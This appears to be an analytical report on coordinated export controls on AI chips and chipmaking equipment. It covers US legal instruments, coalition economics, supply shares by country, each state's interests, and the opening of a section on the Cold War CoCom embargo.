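# Coordinated AI Export Controls and the Distribution of AI Capacity Among States

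## What export controls do and when a coalition's controls can work

An export control is a law that forbids sending a listed item, service or piece of know-how abroad without a government licence. Governments use these laws for weapons and for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a study for the US Congress, traces the American peacetime system to the 1940s, when the United States was the leading supplier of many goods and the only supplier in some sectors. In October 2022 the United States placed broad new controls on sales to China of the chips that train and run AI models and the machines that make advanced chips. Some of its allies later restricted chipmaking machines too.

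A coalition is a group of states that apply similar controls against the same target. A third country, which is neither a controlling supplier nor the target, can buy the controlled item, host it or resell it. Whether controls keep advanced AI from the target depends on who else can make the item, who else can buy it and pass it on, and whether each government that could restrict it wants to.

### From the control list to the single letter

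The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules. Its basic instrument is the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of controlled item a classification number. Listed items can still be exported, but the exporter may need a licence, depending on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS decides each application under a stated review policy. For controlled chips bound for China, that policy was for some years generally a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would refuse a licence unless the applicant gave them a reason to grant it. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a think-tank survey of the law as of early 2025, describes this as a legal licence requirement that was in practice a ban. Japan reportedly attached no such presumption to its 2023 controls on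 chipmaking machines, so two governments can list the same item and still control it rather differently.

Some controls depend on who the buyer is. Exporters need a licence to supply the companies, institutes and people on the Entity List, including the Chinese technology company Huawei. Other controls depend on how an item will be used. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence even for an unlisted item if it will be used to make advanced chips in China. American citizens and firms have also needed a licence to support that work, even when it involves no American product.

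Much of the relevant equipment comes from outside the United States, and two rules extend American jurisdiction to foreign-made goods. The first, the de minimis rule, covers a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than a set percentage of its value. For a German machine worth $1 million with $80,000 of controlled American parts, the figure is 8 percent. According to BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, only parts that would themselves need authorisation for the same destination count. For some goods, any amount of controlled American content is enough. Under BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content*, these include powerful foreign-made computers that contain controlled American chips and are bound for certain countries.

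The foreign direct product rule can cover goods that contain no American parts. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item is subject to American law if it meets two conditions. It must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. It must also be going to a specified destination or buyer. For advanced computing chips, the buyers include any company, anywhere, whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a listed group of countries that includes China, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore is covered. The exporter must have "knowledge" of where the item is going, but being aware of a high probability counts as knowledge. Almost every chip factory uses some American equipment, so the rule applies very widely, including to the firms of allied states.

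Sharing technology within a country can also count as an export. If a company in the United States gives a foreign national access to controlled technology, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country, so the company may need a licence to share the technology with a foreign engineer on its own staff.

BIS normally publishes these requirements, but it can also impose one on a single firm by private letter. In an "is informed" letter, BIS tells the company which items, destinations or activities require a licence and how officials will review its applications (BIS, 2024). Ignoring the letter carries the same penalties as breaking a published rule. The letter binds only its recipient, unlike an Entity List designation, which applies to everyone who deals in goods under American jurisdiction. BIS sent such letters to some chip companies in 2022 before it announced the public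 restrictions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS List Shows Companies Suspected of Shipping Controlled Items to Russia* (2024).

In the instrument's most unusual use so far, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the AI company Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to obtain a licence before giving foreign nationals anywhere access to two of its models, including through deemed exports, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that BIS had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The head of BIS told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The department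 withdrew the order on 30 June. A government can impose such a control within a day, but the control does not bind other supplier states.

### One state, a coalition, nearly everyone

The United States at first imposed the October 2022 controls unilaterally. Casey calls coordination "plurilateral" when a limited group of like-minded states restricts sales to a common target, and reserves "multilateral" for arrangements open to almost any state that accepts their terms. CoCom, the Cold War embargo committee, was not multilateral in this sense, although its full name included the word.

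US Code's *Statement of policy* (2019) calls multilateral controls "most effective" and unilateral controls on widely available goods generally less effective. But wider membership does not always help, because a near-universal arrangement usually includes the target or its friends. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, has dozens of member states, including Russia. Adding an item requires consensus and, as CSIS reports, takes up to three years. The founding document also rules out directing the arrangement against any state or group of states. The arrangement can help keep dangerous goods from buyers whom every member distrusts, but it is unsuitable for a control aimed at China.

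The right breadth also depends on the technology. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) contrasts controls on Soviet weapons improvement with controls on chemical weapons, which need much simpler technology that many countries have. A form of control that made sense against the Soviet Union could therefore be both useless and burdensome when applied to chemical weapons.

None of these arrangements creates a binding legal duty. Each government acts under its own statutes, which differ considerably. CSIS found that allies can generally put advanced chips and chipmaking tools on national control lists, but that most lack close equivalents of the US Entity List, US persons rule and foreign direct product rule. Coalition members that all restrict chipmaking tools may therefore leave different gaps. One may still allow exports of spare parts, while another may allow repair work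 or sales through a foreign subsidiary.

### Four results that a control may be judged by

Governments sometimes restrict exports to signal disapproval, or to keep their own firms out of a trade they find repugnant, and such a control can succeed even if the target buys the same thing elsewhere. The AI controls have a more practical purpose, and four results are relevant to it:

- *Denial*: the target does not get the item.
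- *Cost*: the target gets the item or a replacement, but spends more money, labour or electricity on it.
- *Delay*: the target reaches a given capability later than it otherwise would have.
- *Lead*: the coalition stays ahead in capability by a margin it considers sufficient.

Success at one of these does not imply success at the next. After October 2022, the American chip designer Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly slower chips. According to CSIS, BIS later judged that these offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", so the controls had denied China little beyond the listed chips. Raising the target's costs may not delay it if its government is willing to pay them. Delaying the target may not preserve a lead, because controls also affect the countries that impose them. A 2007 US Defense Department study concluded that strict controls on space technology had pushed other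 countries, many of them allies, into building space industries that then competed with American firms. Casey notes that some analysts dispute this, but it is plausible that lost sales leave domestic firms with less money for research.

According to *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026), the political scientist David Baldwin argued that economic instruments should be judged against what would have happened without them, since full compliance almost never happens. For controls meant to delay a capability, the comparison is with the date the target would have reached it without the controls, which nobody observes. The strength of China's models is therefore weak evidence of whether controls worked. If the models lag, for example, they might have lagged anyway.

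Officials have not settled on one of the four aims. BIS described part of its December 2024 rule as meant to "impair the capability" of certain destinations to make advanced chips, which could mean denial, cost or delay. A year earlier, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had described a far more ambitious aim, keeping the lead, when she said of China, "No way are we going to let them catch up." American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* (2026) recommends treating controls as a way to slow China's progress rather than stop it, on the ground that the Cold War embargo delayed its targets but did not prevent them from acquiring technology.

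### The conditions for denial

A coalition can deny a technology to a target state only if four conditions hold at once: its members hold the supply, every member restricts it in practice, third countries do not let it through, and the target cannot make or find a substitute in time. Strength in one condition does not make up for failure in another. For example, a coalition that makes every unit of some machine still fails to deny it to the target if one member keeps shipping it there.

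The coalition starts with a strong hold on supply because a few American, Japanese and Dutch firms dominate chipmaking equipment. For every member to restrict that supply, each needs legal authority, enforcement staff and political will. CSIS concludes that a lack of legal authority cannot by itself explain why allies lagged behind the United States, because Japan and the Netherlands imposed controls in 2023 under existing laws. The other explanations are diplomacy and political will, which are harder to fix through legislation.

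Leakage occurs when controlled items, or the use of them, reach the target through smuggling, resale, subsidiaries or rental. It can happen without anyone breaking the law. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports of certain chemicals, including hydrogen fluoride, to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS, Japanese firms moved production of the chemicals to their South Korean subsidiaries. US controls also leaked when they barred sales of advanced chips to the Chinese military but allowed sales to Chinese companies, because shell companies bought the chips for the military. The 2022 rules therefore cover all of China.

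*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the best-known explanation of why a handful of states can attempt export controls. Some nodes in global economic networks have far more connections than others, and a state with authority over such a node can use it in two ways. It can gather information from what passes through the node (the "panopticon effect"), or it can deny adversaries access (the "chokepoint effect"). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. An export licensing system works mainly through the chokepoint effect, though BIS also learns from each application who wants to buy what.

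Farrell and Newman set two conditions. The state needs effective jurisdiction over the node and suitable domestic institutions and norms. Their case studies were the SWIFT system for messages between banks and the internet. In chipmaking, different states meet the two conditions. The Netherlands has jurisdiction over ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto chips, but its legal tools are narrow. The United States has broad legal tools but no such company. It uses the foreign direct product rule to try to gain the jurisdiction it lacks.

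### Why the last supplier matters

The theory of weaponized interdependence locates power without measuring it. Three economists have supplied a measure. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model a country that buys an input from several foreign suppliers whose versions are imperfect substitutes. How imperfect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution: if one version becomes 1 percent dearer relative to another, buyers cut their relative purchases of it by about σ percent. Suppose that suppliers who account for a share *s* of the country's spending on the input withdraw. The cost index of the input, meaning the cheapest way to obtain one effective unit of it, then rises by the factor

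(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1)).

In this type of model (constant elasticity of substitution), the cost index *P* raised to the power 1 − σ is a sum with one term per supplier, and each term's fraction of the sum equals that supplier's share of spending. Withdrawal removes a fraction *s* of the sum, leaving 1 − *s* of it. Raising the remaining sum to the power 1/(1 − σ) gives the new cost index, and hence the formula.

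| Share of spending withdrawn | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

With σ = 3, a coalition with half the supply makes the input 1.4 times as costly. At 90 percent the factor is 3.2, and at 99 percent it is 10, so a fixed budget buys a tenth as much. A supplier with 9 percent of the market raises the factor from 1.4 to about 1.6 if it joins a coalition that has 50 percent, but from 3.2 to 10 if the coalition already has 90 percent. The last holdout therefore matters far more than its size suggests. It also has the most to gain by staying out and backfilling, which means taking over the sales that the others have given up. Full denial is the limit in which the coalition's share *s* reaches 1 and the cost becomes infinite.

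Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that an alternative supplier with even 10 percent of the market lets a medium-sized economy withstand much of a dominant power's coercion. Their main example is finance, where the American-led coalition often controls more than 80 or 90 percent of the financial services a country buys from abroad. They expect that the coalition's power would grow considerably if Singapore joined.

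The formula's most important assumption is that prices stay constant, which means that the remaining suppliers can expand freely at the old price. But a chip factory takes years to build. If the holdout's factories are already full, buyers bid up its price or go without, and the true cost is higher than the table indicates, at least for a while. The model also treats the target as too small to move world prices, which is a doubtful description of China, and it covers the medium run, after buyers have rearranged their purchases. The paper calls elasticities like σ notoriously difficult to estimate. It uses 6 for goods and non-financial services combined and 1.78 for finance, and neither figure is much of a guide to the value for a particular machine. If σ is 1 or less, losing any single supplier's version stops production altogether.

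Leakage limits how far an embargo can raise the cost index. If smugglers could deliver any quantity of the withdrawn goods at a 50 percent mark-up, the index could never rise by more than 50 percent, even if the embargo were complete on paper. Real smuggling has limited capacity, so the effect of leakage depends on the quantity that gets through as well as the price.

An export control can sharply raise the cost of an input while doing little harm to the whole economy. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) gives the loss to a targeted country as β/(σ − 1) × log(1/(1 − Ω)), where Ω is the share of the country's total spending that goes to the withheld goods and β captures returns to scale. With β = 0.8, σ = 3 and Ω at 1 percent, the loss is about 0.4 percent of output. By this measure, the loss from withholding AI chips would be very small, even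 if the country's AI developers faced a tenfold rise in costs. For a government that wants to hold back one technology, the developers' costs are the relevant measure.

These models also concern coercion, in which a dominant state threatens a loss to win a concession and would prefer never to impose it. A government that wants denial imposes the loss from the start and offers no way to end it. The loss is calculated the same way, but the target's incentives are worse for the coalition, because the target gains nothing by complying and can recover only by finding a substitute. Clayton and colleagues found from company earnings calls and analyst reports that Chinese firms responded to the semiconductor controls by increasing research and development at home.

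### How long the target needs

How long export controls remain effective depends partly on domestic substitution, in which the target makes for itself what it used to import. Suppose the target makes 10 units a year of something it needs 100 of, and its output grows by 60 percent a year. If its need stays constant, it becomes self-sufficient in about five years. If its need also grows by 60 percent a year, output stays at a tenth of the need, and the shortfall widens from 90 units to more than 900 over five years. If its need grows by 30 percent a year, catching up takes about eleven years.

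Which case applies depends partly on what the computing power is for. A military that wants one particular capability needs a roughly fixed amount, which may even fall as engineers learn to do more with less. A developer that wants to match the best models in the world needs as much as its rivals use, and that amount grows. Over the same years, a control can therefore stop blocking a fixed capability and still help to preserve a lead.

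Controls on chips reduce what the target can import, while controls on chipmaking machines can slow the growth of its own output. If they cut that growth from 60 percent to 40 percent a year, self-sufficiency against a fixed need takes almost seven years instead of five. Stockpiles shorten the period of shortage. In the five-year example the shortfalls add up to about 340 units, so a target that had bought three and a half years' supply before the control took effect would never run short. A coalition that announces controls months before it enforces them gives the target time to stockpile. Chip controls can also speed up the growth of the target's output, because domestic manufacturers gain the customers that foreign suppliers may no longer serve. Casey cites a study of India's space programme, which had to work around foreign controls for decades. According to the study, a target willing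 to invest heavily for fifteen to twenty years will eventually reach a threshold capacity.

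## Which states hold AI capacity and what each wants from it

Companies from the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea make nearly all the chipmaking machines, processors and memory that advanced AI requires. China makes some of each, buys more chipmaking machines than any other country, and develops more leading AI models than any country except the United States. The table below gives the latest shares at each layer of supply. Most come from *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a survey of the chip industry; Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the AI field; and the research group Epoch AI. The electricity shares are International Energy Agency estimates. In the rows on tools, chips and memory, a firm counts towards the country where it is headquartered, wherever its factories are.

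| Layer and measure | United States | Allies and Taiwan | China | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools: sales of the 20 largest makers, 2024 | 43% | Japan about 26%, Netherlands 26% | 3.5% | Singapore 0.7% |
| Contract chipmaking: revenue of the ten largest firms as a share of the market, early 2026 | 3% | Taiwan 78%, South Korea 6.5% | 8% | Israel 0.8% |
| High-bandwidth memory: leading makers | Micron | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | none | none |
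| AI compute by designer of the chips, end of 2025 | over 96% | not counted | under 4% | not counted |
| AI compute by owner of the chips, end of 2025 | at least 71% | part of the remaining 24% | just over 5% | part of the remaining 24% |
| Data centres of all kinds: number, 2025 | 5,427 | Germany 529, United Kingdom 523 | 449 | Brazil 197, India 153 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | South Korea 5; Canada, France and United Kingdom 1 each | 30, and 1 from Hong Kong | none listed |
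| AI researchers | largest number | no comparable figure | 41 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024 | Switzerland and Singapore lead per head |
| Investment in generative AI | more than China and Europe combined | Europe well below the US | well below the US, but large state funds | no comparable figure |
| Electricity used by data centres of all kinds, 2024 | 45% | Europe 15% | 25% | 15%, including Japan and South Korea |

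### Tools, factories and memory

American, Dutch and Japanese firms account for about 95 percent of sales by the 20 largest toolmakers. *Taiwan at the Core* gives Japan 20.8 percent, but that total omits two Japanese firms on the paper's own list, Advantest and SCREEN. Including them raises Japan's share to 26.9 percent. That figure still counts "SEMS", which appears to be the South Korean toolmaker SEMES, and without it Japan has 25.5 percent. The list leaves out smaller Chinese toolmakers, so it probably understates China's share a little.

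Two other estimates are similar. American Action Forum, citing the Semiconductor Industry Association, puts the 2024 shares of value added at 41 percent for the United States, 24 percent for Europe and 24 percent for Japan. Value added is roughly a firm's sales minus what it pays its suppliers, so these shares may differ from the sales figures. Isaacs (2025) testified to the US Senate for the same association that American firms had almost half the equipment market and that nearly all the rest was in allied countries.

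These totals are a poor guide to any one country's leverage, because a country with a modest share of total sales can be the sole source of something essential. Chipmaking tools do different jobs, and a factory needs all of them. An etching machine, for example, cuts a pattern into the silicon but cannot replace the lithography machine that prints it. American firms lead in most categories, including etching and process control, but the most advanced chips also require ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Four Japanese companies supply about three-quarters of the world's high-end photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which lithography machines print, and have a near-monopoly on the kind that EUV needs. The cost formula in the previous section therefore works only for one type of machine or material at a time.

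Fabrication is even more concentrated, and becoming more so. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), had 72.3 percent of world foundry revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 60.1 percent three years earlier. Over the same period Samsung's share fell from 12.4 to 6.5 percent, while SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, stayed at about 5 percent. These shares cover all contract chipmaking, including cheap chips for cars and appliances. Taiwan's position is even stronger in leading AI chips, virtually all of which TSMC makes, according to Stanford HAI.

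Some of this production is moving to the United States, where TSMC's expansion began operating in 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *2024 State of Industry Report* (2024) cites a forecast that the United States will have 28 percent of world capacity for advanced chips (those below 10 nanometres) by 2032. That figure covers all factories in the country, including TSMC's, so American capacity can grow considerably without any American company learning to do what TSMC does.

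High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory mounted beside an AI chip to feed it data quickly. Without enough of it, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data, so a country that can make processors but not HBM still depends on imports. The leading makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could be around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

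American companies had about 69 percent of the overall chip design market in 2024, Taiwanese companies 17 percent and Chinese companies 12 percent, according to *Taiwan at the Core*. The split for AI chips is much more lopsided.

### Three ways to count compute

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. American Action Forum writes that US firms "control a large share" of it and gives 96 percent for the last quarter of 2025. This figure is based on AI Index estimates, which group compute by the company that *designed* the chips. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the rated computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Of 17.07 million H100-equivalents, Nvidia designed 11.38 million, Google 3.10 million and Amazon 1.88 million, or 96 percent in total. AMD, which is also American, and Huawei designed the rest, so the American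 share by this measure is a little above 96 percent.

The shares are more reliable than the total. In the AI Index series, world compute grows by only about half a million H100-equivalents in the final quarter of 2025. But Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip sales, shows the five designers shipping about 4.5 million that quarter, with Huawei accounting for 3 percent. Epoch AI later estimated that Google owned about 5 million, or roughly a quarter of the world's compute, which implies a total closer to 20 million. All these figures are based on company accounts and analysts' guesses. For individual chips, the 90 percent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* mostly span a factor of about two. The figures also measure theoretical performance, which real workloads may not reach.

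The distribution is different when measured by ownership. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the largest American owners. The remaining quarter belonged to smaller cloud companies, AI developers and other buyers in many countries. Some of these were American too, so 71 percent is a minimum for the total American share.

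The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, drawing on the same Epoch AI database, puts China at about 11 percent, measuring compute in gigawatts of electric power. A likely reason is that the chips Chinese companies own, mostly Huawei's and Nvidia's slower export versions, do roughly half as much computing per watt as the average.

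The third measure is *location*, for which the evidence is poor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not break down chip locations by country, though it notes that American cloud companies often build abroad and that most Chinese-owned chips are probably in China. The AI Index counts data centres of every kind and size, so a small server hall counts the same as a site with 100,000 AI chips. The United Kingdom ranks ahead of China on that count, but it certainly does not have more AI compute.

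The same chip can count toward different countries depending on the measure. If Microsoft buys Nvidia processors, installs them in Abu Dhabi and rents them to a company in Singapore, the designer and owner are American, the location is Emirati and the user is Singaporean. Use is in effect a fourth measure. The user and the owner often differ even within the United States, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies.

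For export controls, the three measures correspond to different powers. Because American companies design the chips, the US government can decide who may buy new ones. American owners can refuse to rent their chips to particular customers, either by choice or on government orders. Location matters mostly after the sale, because the host state supplies the electricity and has its own police and courts. Washington can do little about a chip already installed there except threaten to withhold the next shipment. The 96 percent figure is therefore good evidence of American power over future sales of AI chips, but much weaker evidence about who can use existing ones.

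### Models, researchers, money and electricity

The United States produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, China 30, South Korea 5 and all of Europe 2. Epoch AI compiles the list by hand, choosing models that advance the state of the art, attract many citations or have historical importance, so the counts give only a rough ranking. Poleg added up the estimated training compute of frontier models in the same database and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. American models appear to use more compute than Chinese ones, but several American companies no longer disclose enough to confirm this. A gap in compute would not show how far Chinese models trail American ones, because developers can partly make up for scarce compute with better methods.

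China is strongest in research. It leads the world in AI publications, citations and patent grants, and it had 41 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI found that the number moving there had fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. Export controls can do little about this. They can require licences for the transfer of particular know-how, but published research is open to everyone, and a Chinese engineer trained in China needs no permission to work there. American Action Forum notes that China has advantages in data, manufacturing and people, and that compute is one of the few inputs to AI that is both scarce and controllable.

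Private investment in generative AI is far higher in the United States than in China and Europe combined, though Stanford HAI cautions that private figures understate Chinese spending, since state-run guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even at the same prices, Chinese developers can therefore buy less compute with their AI revenue, and they depend more on the state or on profits from other businesses.

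China, however, leads in electricity, generating about a third of the world's total and more than twice as much as the United States. The AI Index estimates that all AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about what New York state uses at its peak. With its grid, China could use twice as much power for the same computation, though this would be expensive. Cheap, plentiful power makes inferior chips more useful, but it cannot replace missing ones. A control that leaves China with less efficient chips may therefore raise its costs without greatly reducing its computing capacity, if it can make enough of those chips.

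### What each government wants

Governments set out their aims for AI in strategies, budgets and laws, but most of these contain little direct discussion of export controls, so their interest in the controls must be inferred from what they hope to build or sell. Stanford HAI calls AI sovereignty, a state's ability to run AI on its own terms, a "central organizing principle" of recent policy. The term covers different ambitions, from making every component at home to renting foreign chips housed within the country.

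The *United States* wants to lead at the frontier and wants the rest of the world to use American technology. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, proposed exporting the full stack of chips, models, software and standards to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. It also called for checks on where exported chips end up and new controls on parts of chipmaking machines. The plan asked allies not to supply what the United States restricts, and threatened those that did with the foreign direct product rule and tariffs. I-Connect007 notes that two later initiatives serve the export aim. These are the AI Exports Program and Pax Silica, a set of agreements with partner states on supply chains for chips and AI.

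These aims conflict in practice, though they are compatible in principle. Every large sale to a third country creates another place from which a Chinese customer might rent or divert compute, while every refusal gives that country a reason to look at Chinese suppliers. Officials in the Trump administration also reportedly disagree about whether Nvidia should keep selling chips designed for the Chinese market. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, cites these disputes and argues that they make the American commitment to controls look uncertain. Allies asked to give up sales will want to know whether American firms are doing the same.

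*China* wants to produce its own AI inputs and adopt AI quickly. In October 2025 the Communist Party's leadership, in its proposals for the next five-year plan, called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and other core technologies. Two months earlier the State Council had issued its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to have AI agents and smart devices in use across more than 70 percent of target sectors and applications by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. China opposes the export controls, but it does not simply want them lifted, because unlimited imports would help its AI developers while hurting its chipmakers, who need domestic customers. It may prefer to buy foreign inputs selectively until it can replace them. Wide deployment also requires many chips for running models, and these can be less advanced than the chips used to train frontier models.

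The *Netherlands'* interest is overwhelmingly commercial, apart from its security ties to Washington. ASML had 23 percent of the top 20 chip toolmakers' 2024 sales, the largest share of any company, while no Dutch developer had a notable AI model in 2025. The Dutch state would bear much of the cost of a ban on ASML's sales to China and gain little directly from an American lead in models. This suggests that it prefers narrow controls on the most advanced machines, which it can justify on security grounds and license itself.

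*Japan* has a similar position with a wider range of products. Its AI Basic Plan of December 2025 aims to make it the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and the government is spending heavily to revive advanced chipmaking at home. But its toolmakers sell far more abroad than at home. Park reports that the 2023 decision to restrict tool exports was controversial in Tokyo, where some officials and business leaders feared provoking Beijing and harming firms that rely heavily on Chinese customers. Dependence on foreign sales did not prevent those restrictions, but it probably makes Japan slower to extend controls from advanced equipment to the older machines that bring in much of the revenue.

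*South Korea* sells memory chips and wants to build AI models. President Lee Jae-myung's government aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, and in October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply the state and several large companies with more than 260,000 AI chips. South Korean firms accounted for 21 percent of world chip sales in 2024, second only to American firms, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025). Samsung and SK Hynix also own large memory factories in China, which need foreign tools and spare parts. The government therefore has reasons to keep American chips coming in and the factories in China running. American export controls can hurt South Korean companies by restricting the tools they buy for those factories or the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they sell.

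*Taiwan* depends on chip exports more than any other supplier, but China claims the island and threatens to take it by force, so the Taiwanese government has a stronger security motive to deny China chips. In June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of companies that Taiwanese firms may not supply without a permit. It is warier of US efforts to move chip production to America. Many in Taiwan think other countries have a reason to defend the island because advanced chipmaking is concentrated there, so they can support limits on exports to China and still be reluctant to share the factories.

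*European, British and Canadian* plans mostly aim to give domestic researchers and companies access to compute. The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 proposed up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. If each chip matched an H100, all five would have about a tenth of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025. The newest chips are several times as powerful, so the real gap would be smaller, though Google is buying them too. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 aims to expand public AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030. Canada's federal budget of November 2025 set aside C$926 million over five years for public AI infrastructure.

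All these projects are likely to run mainly on American chips. Their sponsors have little reason to object when Washington denies chips to China, but much more if it rations them among friendly states. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration withdrew before it took effect, would have done so by giving 18 close partners nearly free access and setting limits for most other states, including some members of the European Union. The European Commission complained that the rule divided the single market. European governments may therefore support controls in principle and still invest in alternatives to American suppliers as insurance.

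The *Gulf states* have money, energy and land, and want to host AI data centres. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about a sixth of the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. Saudi Arabia set up a state-backed company, Humain, for the same purpose that month. Both countries need American export licences to get chips for their data centres, which gives Washington strong leverage as long as no other supplier can deliver comparable chips in quantity. Both also trade extensively with China. So far they have had more to gain from accepting American security conditions than from refusing them, but their aim is to host a profitable industry, and they go along with denying AI to China because the licences require it.

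*Malaysia* and its neighbours in Southeast Asia want much the same but have less capital of their own. Malaysia's five-year plan of July 2025 aims to make the country an "AI nation" by 2030. The data centres in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, serve both American and Chinese companies. Malaysia earns rent from both, so its best policy is to keep both as customers. Its government may agree to police smuggling, which brings it little revenue, but be much less willing to turn away lawful Chinese tenants.

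*India* has ties to both blocs. Through its IndiaAI Mission, the government offers domestic developers subsidised use of more than 38,000 AI chips. In its February 2026 budget, it proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. India joined Pax Silica that month, but it remains a member of BRICS with China and Russia. It has long been subject to export controls on nuclear and space technology, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have limited its chip imports too. As a rival of China, India is unlikely to want China well supplied with chips. It is equally unlikely to endorse a system in which a few states decide who may buy computers, unless it is one of those states.

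### Few makers, many buyers

Comparing who makes chipmaking tools with who buys them shows how the costs of an export control differ between states. The purchase figures for 2024 come from SEAJ (2025), the Japanese equipment makers' association, and those for 2025 from SEMI, an international association. The figures count purchases by destination, so China's includes tools for foreign-owned factories there.

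| Country or region | Share of tool sales by makers' home, 2024 | Share of tool purchases, 2024 | Share of tool purchases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (purchases: North America) | 43% | 12% | 8% |
| Netherlands (purchases: all Europe) | 26% | 4% | 2% |
| Japan | about 26% | 7% | 7% |
| Taiwan | none in the top 20 | 14% | 23% |
| South Korea | about 1% or less | 17% | 19% |
| China | 3.5% | 42% | 37% |

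The three countries that make nearly all the tools have few customers at home. China spent $49.3 billion on tools in 2025, more than four times as much as North America and 17 times as much as Europe. Much of this went on equipment for making older kinds of chip, which the controls mostly allow. A complete ban on sales to China would cost toolmakers more than a third of their market unless factories elsewhere bought more. This can happen. As AI demand grew, Taiwan's spending rose by 90 percent and South Korea's by 26 percent while China's barely changed, so China's share fell from 42 to 37 percent. Supplier states therefore lose less by giving up Chinese sales during a boom in AI chips than they would during a slump.

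Finished AI chips also have few makers, and a handful of American companies have bought most of the chips so far. But many more states could buy them, because to install tens of thousands of chips, a state needs only money, electricity, a building and a licence. It does not need its own toolmaker, foundry or notable AI model. Europe 2031 counts a few very large planned projects outside the United States, China and Europe with a combined capacity of almost 24 gigawatts, more than the 21 gigawatts it projects for all of Europe in 2031. Some of those projects will be late or never open, but there are already too many possible hosts for a coalition of toolmakers and chip designers to include them all as members.

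The makers and the buyers also want different things from the same controls. Among the makers, the Netherlands and Japan give up sales to protect a lead that belongs mainly to American developers. Park argues that the United States should acknowledge these uneven costs and compensate its allies if it wants the arrangement to last. The buyers give up little by agreeing not to resell chips to China, as long as they receive enough chips themselves. But China's ability to build its own supply depends on the toolmakers, so the buyers can do little to stop it. The United States therefore has to negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan over lost revenue, and with the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia over access to chips and the policing of resale.

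## The Cold War embargo committee, 1949 to 1994

The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree which technologies to keep from the Soviet bloc. Its founders settled the framework in November 1949, it began work in Paris on 1 January 1950, and its members disbanded it in 1994. No other American-led coalition has tried for so long to deny technology to a rival great power, which is why both critics and supporters of the AI controls cite its record.

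### A committee without a treaty

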